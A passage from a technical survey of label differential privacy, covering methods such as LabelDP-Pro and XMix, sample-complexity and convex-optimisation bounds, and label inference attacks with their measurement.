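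Ghazi and colleagues adapted DP-SGD to label DP in LabelDP-Pro, which they designed for small ε. With ten labels and ε = 0.1, randomised response reports the true label 10.9% of the time and each wrong label 9.9% of the time, so the reports contain very little information about the true label. DP-SGD instead adds noise once per batch, so hundreds of records share it.

LabelDP-Pro then removes part of this noise. The true average gradient of a batch is a weighted average of the gradients its records would have under each possible label, but the noise points in all directions. If a model has a million parameters and a batch has 1,000 records with ten possible labels each, there are 10,000 candidate gradients. Projecting the noisy gradient onto the space they span leaves at most about 10% of the noise's length and doesn't change the true gradient.

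Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a random batch and compute a noisy gradient as in DP-SGD.
2. Draw a second random batch and use only its features to find the candidate gradients for every possible label.
3. Find the weighted average of the candidates that is closest to the noisy gradient.
4. Use this average to update the model.

Only the first part uses private labels, and the rest is post-processing. The second batch is necessary because DP-SGD's privacy calculation assumes that nobody knows which records are in a batch. Projecting onto candidates from the first batch could reveal which records it contains, so the curator would have to add more noise. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, accuracy was 91.1% with a separate batch and 65.9% when the first batch was reused.

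The table shows the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly.

| | Randomised response | Two-stage training | ALIBI | DP-SGD | LabelDP-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 85.6 | 91.1 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.5 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 82.5 | 90.9 | 94.1 |
| MNIST, ε = 1 | 51.3 | 83.3 | 94.1 | 92.8 | 94.3 |
| MNIST, ε = 2 | 96.7 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 93.8 | 95.4 |
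| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 24.6 | 27.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.5 | 10.0 | 35.8 | 34.4 | 36.9 | 40.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | 17.0 | 60.9 | 51.3 | 43.5 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2 | 77.6 | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.4 | 52.0 |

LabelDP-Pro is the most accurate at small ε, but noisy labels can probably achieve more than the table shows. At ε = 1, Zhao, Wu and colleagues reached 95.3% on MNIST with plain randomised response, and Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues reached 60.0% on CIFAR-10. The ε for DP-SGD and LabelDP-Pro may also follow the add-or-remove convention, which allows up to 2ε for a changed label.

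Learning from unlabelled images raised accuracy much more than projection did. When Ghazi and colleagues first trained a network on the CIFAR-10 images without labels, accuracy at ε = 0.05 rose from 10.1% to 85.1% for DP-SGD and from 16.0% to 85.5% for LabelDP-Pro. With this first step, DP-SGD protects only the labels, because the step uses the features without noise. At ε = 1.6, PATE-FM still reached a higher accuracy than LabelDP-Pro, 93.7% against 87.7%.

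Projection helped more on advertising data from Criteo, where the task was to predict whether a click led to a purchase. Here ε covers all of a person's impressions together. Each score is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Impressions per person | ε | Randomised response | DP-SGD | LabelDP-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
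| 2 | 1 | 0.710 | 0.724 | 0.789 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.804 | 0.741 | 0.793 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.544 | 0.652 | 0.751 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.605 | 0.712 | 0.768 |

Without noise, the score was about 0.824. These results are the strongest evidence in favor of LabelDP-Pro, but hiding purchases from the advertising network itself would require a separate curator that both sides trust.

Each update takes about 200 small steps to find the closest weighted average. Training took 1.1 to 3.8 times as long as with DP-SGD, which is far less extra computation than PATE-FM requires.

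### Adding noise only to the part that depends on the label

*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* takes a more direct approach, which is easiest to see in logistic regression, a simple classifier. Let x be a record's features, p the model's predicted probabilities and y the one-hot vector of the true label. The gradient is

x(p − y)ᵀ = xpᵀ − xyᵀ.

The first part, xpᵀ, depends only on the features and the current model, so it needs no noise. If x has length at most 1, the second part also has length at most 1, while the whole gradient can have length √2. The curator can therefore add less noise, which halves the main noise term in the paper's error bound.

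As in LabelDP-Pro, the public part comes from a separate batch, so it doesn't reveal which records are in the private one. This answers whether label DP can benefit from random batches, a question Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues left open in 2021. In the new bound, the error due to privacy falls with the square of the number of records. The paper's experiments protect other columns and treat the label as public, so they don't test the gain for label DP.

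*Differentially Private 2D Human Pose Estimation* (2025) combines this split with a projection of the noisy part. It too protects details of the images instead of the labels.

### Using the features to clean up noisy labels

Developers can also learn from unlabelled features when they have only randomised labels and no curator. *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar images to find labels that are probably correct. It first trains a network briefly on the randomised labels and selects the images whose labels the network fits best. It then adds images that are similar to these and have the same randomised label. It treats the remaining images as unlabelled and estimates their labels from predictions for similar images.

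Li and colleagues tested this at fixed noise rates and ran no separate privacy experiments. However, their noise has the same form as randomised response, so each rate corresponds to a value of ε.

| CIFAR-10: ε | Accuracy | CIFAR-100: ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 95.9% | 3.3 | 75.2% |
| 0.63 | 93.9% | 2.5 | 68.0% |
| 0.42 | 92.7% | 1.8 | 31.4% |
| 0.19 | 56.5% | – | – |

This accuracy, at ε = 0.42, is higher than the 87.4% that LabelDP-Pro reached at ε = 0.5 after training on unlabelled images. Part of the advantage comes from outside data, because XMix uses DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large collection of other images, to compare images. In a weaker version of XMix, replacing DINOv2 with another image encoder, SimCLR, lowered accuracy at ε = 0.75 from 91.2% to 87.2%.

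XMix also estimates the noise rate, using a correction that Li and colleagues fitted on CIFAR-10 with known noise levels. A developer using randomised response would not need this step, because ε determines the rate.

In these results for photographs, a trusted curator has a clear advantage only at very small ε. XMix falls to 56.5% accuracy at ε of about 0.19, while LabelDP-Pro with unlabelled training reaches 86.6% at ε = 0.18.

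## How much easier learning becomes

Accuracy tables compare particular methods on particular datasets. Learning theorists study how many examples the best possible method would need, which shows how much of the gain comes from the weaker guarantee itself.

### Learning a cut-off

Suppose 10,000 patients each take a different dose of a drug. Patients whose dose is above some unknown cut-off have a side effect, and the others don't. The dose is the feature, the side effect is the label, and a trusted curator wants to estimate the cut-off.

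Under label DP the doses are public, so the curator can sort them. Moving the cut-off within the gap between two neighbouring doses doesn't change which patients are above it. The 10,000 doses therefore allow 10,001 labellings, from "everyone has the side effect" to "no one does", and the curator needs only one candidate cut-off for each.

To choose among them, the curator can use the exponential mechanism, a standard way to pick privately from a list. It gives each candidate c a score q(c), here the number of patients whose label c predicts correctly, and picks c with probability proportional to

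exp(ε · q(c) / 2).

If one patient's label changes, every score changes by 1. This changes each candidate's weight, and the sum of all the weights, by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The probability of picking any candidate is its weight divided by that sum, so this probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

At ε = 1, a cut-off that makes ten more mistakes than the best one is about 148 times less likely to win. There may be thousands of bad cut-offs, however, so their probabilities have to be added up. The chance of picking one with at least t more mistakes than the best is at most

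(number of candidates) × exp(−εt / 2).

With 10,001 candidates and ε = 1, this falls to 5% at t = 24.4, so the curator can be 95% confident of making extra mistakes on at most 24 patients, or 0.24% of them. With a million patients, the limit rises only to 33.

This calculation covers the worst case, in which nearly all the candidates are equally bad. In the example, each step away from the true cut-off adds only one mistake. Unless the true cut-off is near one end, the chosen cut-off makes at most six mistakes with 96% probability.

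### Protecting the doses as well

A cut-off halfway between two patients' doses reveals something about both doses. Label DP allows this, but row-level DP doesn't.

If doses can be any real number, no algorithm with row-level DP can learn a cut-off from a fixed number of examples, however large, for every distribution of doses. Bun, Nissim and colleagues proved this in *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions* for algorithms that must output a cut-off. Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018) extended it in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* to algorithms that may output any rule. Their proof holds even when the algorithm only needs an error of at most 1/16 with probability 15/16, at ε = 0.1 and a very small δ.

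The proof begins with a result from combinatorics. For any algorithm, if there are enough possible doses, there is a large subset of them on which its predictions depend almost entirely on the order of the doses rather than their exact values. On this subset, an accurate algorithm must switch from predicting "no side effect" to "side effect", and part of the switch has to happen at some patient's dose. Changing that dose moves the switch, so the output reveals information about the dose. Alon and colleagues show that with m patients, a private algorithm can switch at no more than roughly 2^(m²) different positions. The real line has infinitely many positions, so no number of patients is enough.

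On a scale with N possible doses, the number of examples only has to grow with log* N, the number of times one must take the logarithm of N before the result is 1 or less. This function grows extremely slowly and, with logarithms to base 2, is only 5 for the 2⁶⁴ values that a 64-bit number can take. Some row-level algorithms come close to this rate if δ is positive. With δ = 0, the requirement grows with log N, which is 64 here. The impossibility result therefore matters less for doses stored on a computer than it first seems to. Label DP still has the advantage that the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on the number of possible doses, even with δ = 0.

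### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

Two measures of a class of rules extend the cut-off example to other learning problems.

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of a class of rules is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Cut-offs have VC dimension 1 because a single dose can be above or below the cut-off, but no cut-off puts the smaller of two doses above it and the larger below. Without privacy, a class is learnable from a finite number of examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

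Beimel and colleagues proved that the same condition is enough for label DP. Their learner works as follows:

1. Take part of the dataset and ignore its labels.
2. List every way in which the rules could label these points, and keep one rule for each labelling.
3. Use the exponential mechanism to choose the rule that best fits the labels in the rest of the dataset.

Only the last step uses labels. The list of possible labelings is fairly short because a class with VC dimension d can label n points in at most about (en/d)^d ways when n is larger than d, far fewer than all 2ⁿ labelings. If a curator applied the exponential mechanism with ε = 1 to 10,000 records and a class with VC dimension 10, the chosen classifier would make at most 164 more mistakes on those records than the best one in the class, with 95% confidence.

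For a fixed ε and target error, the number of examples needed is of the same order as without privacy. But the constants in the proof are very large. To learn a cut-off to within 1% at ε = 1, the theorem's formula gives more than 67 million examples. Much of that number comes from the proof, which allows for all 2ⁿ labellings. The learner may also be too slow to run, since even the shorter list for VC dimension 10 could have about 10³⁴ entries.

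Learning under row-level DP depends on the Littlestone dimension, which is defined by a guessing game. In each round, an opponent names a point, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent announces the true label. The opponent may announce any label as long as at least one rule in the class fits all the answers so far. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force, even against the best learner.

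Alon and colleagues formally define the Littlestone dimension using a tree. Each fork holds a point to be labelled, and its two branches stand for the two possible labels. The dimension is the depth of the largest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom has a rule that fits it.

For cut-offs, the opponent can use binary search. They name a dose in the middle of the remaining range, contradict the learner's prediction, and continue in the half where the cut-off must now lie. With a million possible doses, this forces the learner to make 19 mistakes. If the dose can be any real number, there is always another dose between any two, so the opponent can force any number of mistakes and the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

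Alon and colleagues proved that any class learnable with row-level DP must have a finite Littlestone dimension, but left open whether a finite dimension is enough. Karni and Tsfadia (2026) report in *Private Component-by-Component Learning* that researchers have since shown it is enough when δ is positive. *Ramsey Theorems for Trees and a General 'Private Learning Implies Online Learning'* (2024) extends the requirement to problems with more than two labels.

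All four classes in the table are learnable with label DP, because their VC dimensions are finite.

| The label is positive if | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Learnable with row-level DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| a number equals one unknown value | 1 | 1 | yes |
| a number is above a cut-off, on a scale of a million steps | 1 | 19 | yes |
| a number is above a cut-off, on the real line | 1 | infinite | no |
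| a point is on one side of a straight line in the plane | 3 | infinite | no |

A "no" in the last column means that no private algorithm works for every distribution of the features. An algorithm with row-level DP can still learn to separate the two groups in the last row, for example, if the gap between them is wide enough.

### What label DP still costs

Label DP also increases the number of examples a learner needs. Chaudhuri and Hsu proved a lower bound on this number that depends on the doubling dimension of the class, which roughly measures how many clearly different rules lie in the neighbourhood of any one rule.

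A small calculation shows why such a bound must exist. Suppose the true cut-off is one of two candidates, which disagree about k of the patients. The two possible datasets then differ in k labels, so by group privacy any output is at most e^(kε) times as likely on one as on the other. An algorithm that identifies the right cut-off with 95% probability needs a ratio of at least 0.95/0.05 = 19, so k must be at least 2.94/ε. At ε = 0.1, the cut-offs must disagree about at least 30 patients. If they disagree about 1% of people, the curator needs about 3,000 patients in total. Without privacy, one patient between the two cut-offs would be enough to identify the right one, and a dataset of 300 patients would include such a patient with 95% probability.

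The task gets harder with more candidate rules. If there are 1,000 rules and each pair disagrees about k patients, the same argument gives k ≥ 99 at ε = 0.1. The minimum k grows with the logarithm of the number of rules.

Beimel and colleagues considered the VC dimension a better measure than the doubling dimension because it gives both an upper and a lower bound on the number of examples needed. But their result treats ε as a constant, so it doesn't show how that number grows as ε shrinks.

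### Convex optimisation

Many simple models, including logistic regression, learn by minimising a convex loss. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so training can't get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest. The usual measure of success is the excess loss, or how much worse the trained model does on new data than the best model of its type. The bounds below omit constant and logarithmic factors and are scaled so that the slope of the loss times the width of the parameter space is 1.

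Without privacy, the best possible excess loss after n examples is about 1/√n. For label DP with K labels and ε below 1, Ghazi and colleagues proved in their 2021 paper that randomised response with corrected gradients achieves

K / (ε√n).

For row-level DP, the best possible bound for a model with p parameters is

1/√n + √p / (εn).

The label-DP bound doesn't contain p, the number of parameters. Row-level methods such as DP-SGD add noise in every direction the parameters can move, so the total noise grows with p.

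With n = 1,000,000, K = 2 and ε = 0.5, the label-DP bound is 2 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.004 for a model of any size.

| Parameters p | Row-level bound | Label-DP bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | 0.0016 | 0.004 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 2,250,000 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0073 | 0.004 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.064 | 0.004 |

The label-DP bound is lower only when the model has more than 2.25 million parameters, so the gain appears only when p is well above n. For smaller models the bound is higher, even though label DP is the weaker guarantee, because the method of Ghazi and colleagues randomises each label separately and needs no trusted curator, while the row-level bound assumes one. A curator who needs only label DP can still use the row-level algorithm, since row-level DP implies label DP. With a small model, this gives a lower bound and also protects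 the features.

Neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples. The bounds don't apply to them directly because their losses aren't convex. But the bounds are consistent with the results of Ghazi and colleagues, who reported accuracy about 20 percentage points higher than earlier row-level methods on CIFAR-10.

The same paper proves that no label-DP algorithm can always do better than about 1/√(εn) when ε is small. The proof starts with a dataset in which every record has its own parameter and a random label, so no record helps to predict another. A good fit would have to match each label, but at ε = 0.5 a private algorithm can match each one with probability at most about 62%. Copying each record 1/ε times gives the dependence on ε. The resulting dataset has about εn parameters, so smaller models can do better than this limit.

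### The best bounds without a curator

The factor K makes the first label-DP bound much weaker when there are many labels. Ghazi and colleagues reduced the factor to √K by allowing a positive δ. For each record, the possible gradients span at most K directions, one for each label, so their second algorithm adds Gaussian noise only in those directions.

Chua and colleagues achieved √K with δ = 0 in 2026. As in vector approximation, each person reports one random bit for every possible label, but the probabilities are different. The bit for the true label is 1 with probability 1/2, and every other bit is 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1).

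The analyst can again correct the gradient so that it is right on average. With G_k as the gradient under label k, the corrected gradient is

(2(e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1)) × the sum over all k of (b_k − 1/(e^ε + 1)) · G_k,

where b_k is the reported bit for label k.

The resulting excess loss depends on the range of ε:

| Range of ε | Earlier bound | Bound of Chua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | K / (ε√n) | √K / (ε√n) |
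| from 1 to ln K | K / (e^ε√n) | √(K/e^ε) / √n |
| above ln K | 1/√n | 1/√n |

With 100 labels, a million examples and ε = 1, the bound falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Above ε = 4.6, privacy increases the bound by at most a constant factor. Chua and colleagues also proved that no local method can improve on these rates once n is large enough, even if the analyst can question people repeatedly. In their hard case, the features are irrelevant and the learner only has to estimate how common each label is, which is already as difficult as the bound allows.

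With two labels, the new bound reduces the 0.004 in the earlier example to 0.0028 and lowers the crossing point from 2.25 million parameters to about 840,000. Because the bounds omit constants, these figures are inexact and suggest only that the gain begins when the number of parameters is roughly comparable to the number of records.

With a trusted curator, the error grows even more slowly with K, only as a power of its logarithm, as Chua and colleagues note.

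### Gains in the local and central models

In *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, Zhao and colleagues compare label DP and row-level DP, each under both local and central privacy. They assume that people with similar features have similar label probabilities, but don't fix a type of model. They then derive minimax rates, which give the error of the best possible algorithm on the hardest data that meets the assumptions.

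Consider predicting a number that lies within a known range from d features. If the average label changes at a limited rate as the features change, the squared error above the unavoidable minimum falls at these rates, where N is the number of records and ε is at most 1:

- without privacy: N^(−2/(2+d))
- local label DP: (Nε²)^(−2/(2+d))
- local row-level DP: (Nε²)^(−2/(2+2d))
- central label DP and central row-level DP: N^(−2/(2+d)) + (εN)^(−2/(1+d))

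In the local model, protecting the features has the same effect on the exponent as doubling the number of features. The table shows the results for two features and ε = 0.5, again without constant factors.

| | Error with 1,000,000 records | Records needed for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.0010 | 10,000 |
| Central, label or row-level DP | 0.0012 | 17,000 |
| Local label DP | 0.0020 | 40,000 |
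| Local row-level DP | 0.016 | 4,000,000 |

Learning under local label DP takes a hundredth as many records as learning under local row-level DP. Under label DP, the analyst knows everyone's features and can average the noisy labels of similar people. Under row-level DP, people randomise their features too, so the analyst doesn't know who is similar to whom.

Learning with local label DP still takes more labels than learning without privacy. For small ε, N private labels are about as useful as Nε² exact ones, so a million private labels at ε = 0.1 are about as useful as 10,000 exact ones.

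In the central model, the rates for label DP and row-level DP are the same. In the classification algorithms that Zhao and colleagues use, the curator divides the feature space into small cubes and uses the exponential mechanism to choose a label for each cube. Under label DP, a changed label affects the choice for one cube, while a replaced record under row-level DP can affect two, because it can leave one cube and enter another. Halving ε for each choice makes up for this and increases the error by only a constant factor, so the rate stays the same.

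These rates assume that labels have a known limit. Incomes don't, and a few very high ones can increase the error that privacy adds. The curator, or each person in the local model, then has to cap the labels before adding noise. Lowering the cap reduces the noise needed but distorts the data more. If the labels are known only to have limited variance, the error under local label DP with two features falls only as (Nε²)^(−1/3), although the rate without privacy stays the same. In the central model, protecting only the labels still gains at most a constant factor.

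### Why the results differ

With a trusted curator, label DP makes an impossible task possible in the cut-off example but saves only a constant factor in the rates of Zhao and colleagues. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about the features.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the density of the features is above a fixed minimum everywhere in a known region. Every cube of a given size then contains a predictable minimum share of the people, and the curator can draw the cubes without looking at the data. Their row-level method for numerical labels uses this minimum to set the amount of noise added to each cube's average.

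The same assumption makes the cut-off easy to learn. Suppose the 10,000 doses are spread evenly between 0 and 100 mg. A curator with row-level DP can fix 1,001 evenly spaced cut-offs in advance and choose one with the exponential mechanism. Replacing a patient changes each score by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the chosen cut-off makes at most 19 more mistakes than the best candidate, with 95% confidence. Rounding the best cut-off to the nearest candidate adds at most about five more. The total limit is about 24 extra mistakes, the same as under label DP.

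If all the doses lie between 50.01 and 50.02 mg, these candidates are useless because each one puts every patient on the same side. Under label DP, the curator can see where the doses are and place the candidates between them. Under row-level DP, the curator could search for the right range privately, but on the real line every such search fails for some distribution. The impossibility result applies to algorithms that must work for all distributions.

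The number of features also matters, and Zhao and colleagues keep it fixed while the number of records grows. Splitting the range of each of 20 features in half produces about a million cubes, so a million records would average one person per cube. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. For such data, we can infer little from the constant-factor result about datasets of realistic size. The convex bounds allow the number of parameters to grow with the data, and they show a gain when it does.

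The size of the gain is still unknown for some basic problems in between. One example is learning a flat boundary in a space of 100 features, each measured on a finite scale. Leaving out the dependence on ε and the target error, label DP needs on the order of 100 examples, as does learning without privacy. The best known row-level algorithm, by Karni and Tsfadia, needs on the order of 100,000 or more, but the proven minimum for row-level privacy is only slightly above 100. Protecting the features as well may therefore require anywhere from hardly any more data to a thousand times as much.

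## Whether labels can still be inferred, and how leakage is measured

Anyone who has a trained model and the training features can run the model on those features to predict the training labels. If the model is accurate, most of the predictions match the true labels, which label DP is meant to hide. In *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues call this the simple prediction attack and test it on models trained with randomised response, PATE-FM and ALIBI. Each cell in the table gives a model's accuracy on new images, followed by the percentage of training labels that the attack recovered.

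| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 15.5 / 15.8 | 61.5 / 61.9 | 20.8 / 20.9 | 93.3 / 93.3 |
| RRWithPrior, in-domain prior | 66.3 / 66.3 | 75.4 / 75.7 | 97.0 / 96.2 | 97.1 / 96.5 |
| RRWithPrior, out-of-domain prior | 87.6 / 86.9 | 89.5 / 89.8 | 86.2 / 85.2 | 94.6 / 93.7 |
| PATE-FM | 18.6 / 18.6 | 92.4 / 92.1 | 23.6 / 23.0 | 99.3 / 99.1 |
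| ALIBI | 13.6 / 13.9 | 67.5 / 69.6 | 21.5 / 20.8 | 96.3 / 96.3 |

The attack recovered 86.9% of the CIFAR-10 labels at ε = 0.1 when it used a prior from a model pretrained on other kinds of images (the out-of-domain prior). This rate seems oddly high for such a strict guarantee, since at this ε plain randomised response keeps the true label only slightly more often than a random guess would match it.

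The attack recovers labels because the model has learned to classify images in general, so the two figures in each cell are almost the same. A model that had memorised its training labels would do better on the training images than on new ones, but the model with the out-of-domain prior did slightly worse on them, at 86.9% against 87.6%. The attack recovered almost no labels when the method had learned almost nothing, as with ALIBI at ε = 0.1.

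### No value of ε limits the attacker's accuracy

Wu, Zhou and colleagues prove that for any ε above zero, however small, there are datasets on which an attacker can recover practically every label from the output of an algorithm with ε-label DP. Label DP therefore can't guarantee that an attacker's accuracy will stay below any fixed level short of 100%.

This is obvious if the features determine the labels and the attacker already knows how, as with the tax-band column.

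The proof for an attacker without such knowledge uses a dataset with two kinds of record. Suppose everyone in the north of a town earns over 50,000 and everyone in the south earns less. Each person reports their income category by randomised response at ε = 0.1, so each report has a 52.5% chance of being correct. The bank then trains a simple model that predicts the most common report in each half of the town.

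With 100 people in the north, the model's prediction for the north is right about 69% of the time. With 1,000 people it is right 94% of the time, and with 10,000 it is wrong about one time in 3.5 million. The model then reveals everyone's income category, although it still satisfies label DP at ε = 0.1. Reducing ε only increases the number of people needed for this near-certainty, to about 100 million in each half at ε = 0.001.

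A resident of the north would gain nothing by refusing to send a report, because the other 9,999 reports would almost certainly produce the same majority. The attacker has learned a fact about the north of the town and applied it to the resident.

### Advantage over the Bayes classifier

Wu, Zhou and colleagues therefore compare the attacker with someone who never sees the model but knows exactly how likely each label is for given features. The best that this person can do is to use the Bayes classifier, which picks the most likely label for each record. The attacker's advantage is

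(expected share of training labels the attacker guesses correctly) − (expected share the Bayes classifier guesses correctly).

If 70% of people with David's age and postcode earn over 50,000, the Bayes classifier has a 70% chance of being right about him. An attacker who is right 72% of the time has an advantage of two percentage points. Under (ε, δ)-label DP, the advantage is at most

1 − 2(1 − δ) / (1 + e^ε).

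| ε | Largest possible advantage when δ = 0, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 46.2 |
| 2 | 76.2 |
| 8 | 99.9 |

For small ε the bound is about ε/2, and a δ of 10⁻⁵ adds less than a thousandth of a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, where the image nearly always determines the label, the Bayes classifier should be right almost every time. An attacker who recovers 86.9% of the labels would then have no advantage, because that is below the Bayes classifier's baseline.

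The proof considers one person at a time:

1. Keep all the features and everyone else's labels as they are, but replace David's label with a fixed value, say "up to 50,000", before training.
2. The output now contains no information about David's true label beyond what his features already show. For David, the attacker can do no better than the Bayes classifier.
3. Put his true label back. This changes one label, so label DP limits how much the probability of a correct guess can rise.
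4. Do the same for every other person and average the results.

Suppose the attacker makes a particular guess with probability a when the true label is used and b when the replacement is used. When δ = 0, label DP requires a ≤ e^ε · b. It also requires 1 − b ≤ e^ε · (1 − a), because the same condition applies to the event that the attacker does not make this guess. Under these constraints, a − b is largest when a = e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and b = 1 / (1 + e^ε), which gives the limit in step 3.

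With two labels, the bound is twice as large as it needs to be. The Bayes classifier is right at least half the time, so no attacker can have an advantage above 50 points. The bounds for ε = 2 and ε = 8 are higher than that, so they don't limit the attacker any further. At ε = 1, the largest possible advantage is 23 points. Randomised response reaches this when the two labels are equally likely, because the reported label is correct 73% of the time and a guess without it is correct 50% of the time.

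Step 2 assumes that, given David's own features, his label is independent of everyone else's features and labels. This assumption fails if, for example, the 25 patients on a hospital ward either all have an infection or all don't, with equal probability, and the ward is a public feature. At ε = 0.1, the majority of their 25 randomised reports is then right about 60% of the time, which is ten points better than guessing and twice the improvement the bound would allow.

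The simple prediction attack can also succeed through memorisation. Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 artificial records with 100 features each, which made the labels easy to memorise. At ε = 10, the attack recovered nearly every label. With 100 possible labels, the Bayes classifier was much less accurate than the attack, and the measured advantage was close to the bound. At ε = 0.1, the attack's accuracy dropped sharply.

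### The attack on advertising data

Clicks on advertisements are much harder to predict than the contents of photographs, so they are a better test. Wu, Zhou and colleagues took a million records from Criteo's click logs, in which about 97% of impressions led to no click. An attacker who always guesses "no click" is therefore right about 97% of the time. To correct for this, the paper counts a correct "click" about 32 times as much as a correct "no click". Perfect guessing scores 1, and giving the same answer every time scores 0.5.

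Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for real clicks, so the paper substitutes the best score any of its models achieved on new data, 0.676. The true Bayes classifier can only be better, so this choice, if anything, exaggerates the attacker's advantage.

Even at ε = 8, the attack scored only slightly above the baseline of 0.676. At ε = 2 it scored below the baseline, although it still guessed about 97% of the labels correctly by answering "no click" nearly every time. The theoretical bound at ε = 8 allows an advantage of almost 1. Wu, Zhou and colleagues suspect that a better attack could close part of the gap between the attack's results and this bound, or that the methods are more private than their stated ε implies.

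The models were also poor at small ε, which makes the low leakage less impressive. The paper measured them by log loss, which penalises wrong probabilities, so lower is better. A model that gives every impression the same 3% chance of a click scores 0.135.

| Log loss | No noise | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.129 | 0.204 | 0.360 | 0.651 |
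| Randomised response, corrected for bias | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.151 | 0.177 | 0.646 |
| PATE | 0.130 | 0.151 | 0.164 | 0.194 | 0.248 | 0.676 |

At ε = 2 or below, no method beat the constant prediction. RRWithPrior output "no click" for every record, as its design implies for rare events. A model with a bad log loss can still rank impressions usefully, but these results don't show a good model that also keeps its labels private. Randomised response at ε = 4 comes close, because the model beats the constant prediction and the measured advantage is small.

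### When two companies train one model

Some attacks happen during training. In split learning, one company has the features and another has the labels. The feature company runs the first layers of a network and sends their output to the label company, which runs the remaining layers. The label company returns gradients so the feature company can update its layers. Split learning is a form of vertical federated learning, in which several parties hold different columns of data about the same people.

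In *Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022) show that the feature company can infer labels from the output of its own layers, without knowing any true labels. During training, these layers learn to separate impressions that lead to clicks from those that don't. For each batch, the attacker finds the direction in which the outputs vary most and measures how far each record lies from the average in that direction. This splits the records into two groups, and since clicks are rare, the smaller group probably contains them.

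Sun and colleagues score the attack by the probability that it ranks a random positive record above a random negative one. On about 45 million advertising records, the score was about 0.78 without protection. It was still close to 0.75 when the company holding the labels randomised them at ε = 0.5. They conclude that label DP fails to prevent this leak.

Their own results suggest a milder reading, that the attacker learned a general pattern about clicks. At every ε they tried, the attack scored no higher than the finished model did on new data, as we would expect in that case. But the experiment didn't compare the attacker with someone who had learned the same pattern from other data, so it can't show how much of the 0.75 came from individual labels.

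Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the role of general patterns more directly in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*. They reassigned the labels of images so that the labels no longer matched the natural groups in the images. Several known attacks became much less accurate or failed entirely. The feature company's layers mostly learn to describe the images, and most of the mapping from descriptions to labels happens in the label company's layers. An attacker who looks for groups in the descriptions therefore finds the labels only when those groups match the labels.

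This also suggests an easy defence: letting the label company run more of the layers. In the paper's experiments, moving three layers to the label company made the attacks no better than random guessing. This provides no mathematical guarantee, though, and if the feature company later receives the whole model, it can still use the simple prediction attack.

### Whether inference from general patterns is a breach

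Researchers disagree about whether an accurate guess of this kind violates anyone's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues argue in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that it doesn't. They discuss a method for predicting people's ethnicity from their names and where they live. If a woman moves to another neighbourhood, the prediction changes although her ethnicity does not. In their view, the method has found a relationship between names, places and ethnicity without extracting anything from her record. Wu, Zhou and colleagues take the same position on labels and count only the attacker's advantage as leakage.

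*On the Pitfalls of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) calls the guarantees of label DP "significantly weaker than they appear". According to Wu, Zhou and colleagues, it was the first paper to point out the simple prediction attack. It attributes part of the privacy loss to the release of the features, which label DP does not limit.

How much a release reveals about someone's label depends on what we compare it with. Suppose an observer initially thinks it 5% likely that Carol has a certain illness. A hospital then publishes her features and a model trained at ε = 0.1, which predicts a 60% chance of illness for someone with those features. Carol's own label can move the observer's estimate only to between 57.6% and 62.4%. The estimate would have been about the same if the hospital had left out only her label, but it would have stayed at 5% if the hospital had published nothing.

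Label DP limits the small difference, which is the one that matters when Carol decides whether to let the hospital use her diagnosis. The hospital is deciding whether to release the data at all, so it must also consider the jump from 5% to 60%, which ε doesn't measure. The objection is strongest when the hospital itself made the features public. An advertising network already has the features, so the only new source of harm is the model it collects the data to train.

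The example of the woman who moves house is also less reassuring when there are many features. A prediction from a name and a neighbourhood applies to thousands of people, but if a model uses hundreds of details about Carol, perhaps nobody else shares the combination, and she can't easily change enough of them to escape the prediction. The model must still have learned the pattern from other people, so this isn't a leak of her label in the sense of differential privacy, though that may make little difference to Carol.

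### An attacker who does not have the features

So far the attacker has had all the features, but someone who downloads a published model may not have them. Wu, Zhou and colleagues show that in that case row-level DP protects the labels better than label DP, even if the labels are the only sensitive part of the data.

Without the features or the model, the stranger can only guess the most common label. On CIFAR-10, where all ten categories are equally common, that guess is right 10% of the time. For independent records, row-level DP limits the advantage over this much lower baseline by the same formula as before. At ε = 0.1, the stranger is therefore right at most about 15% of the time.

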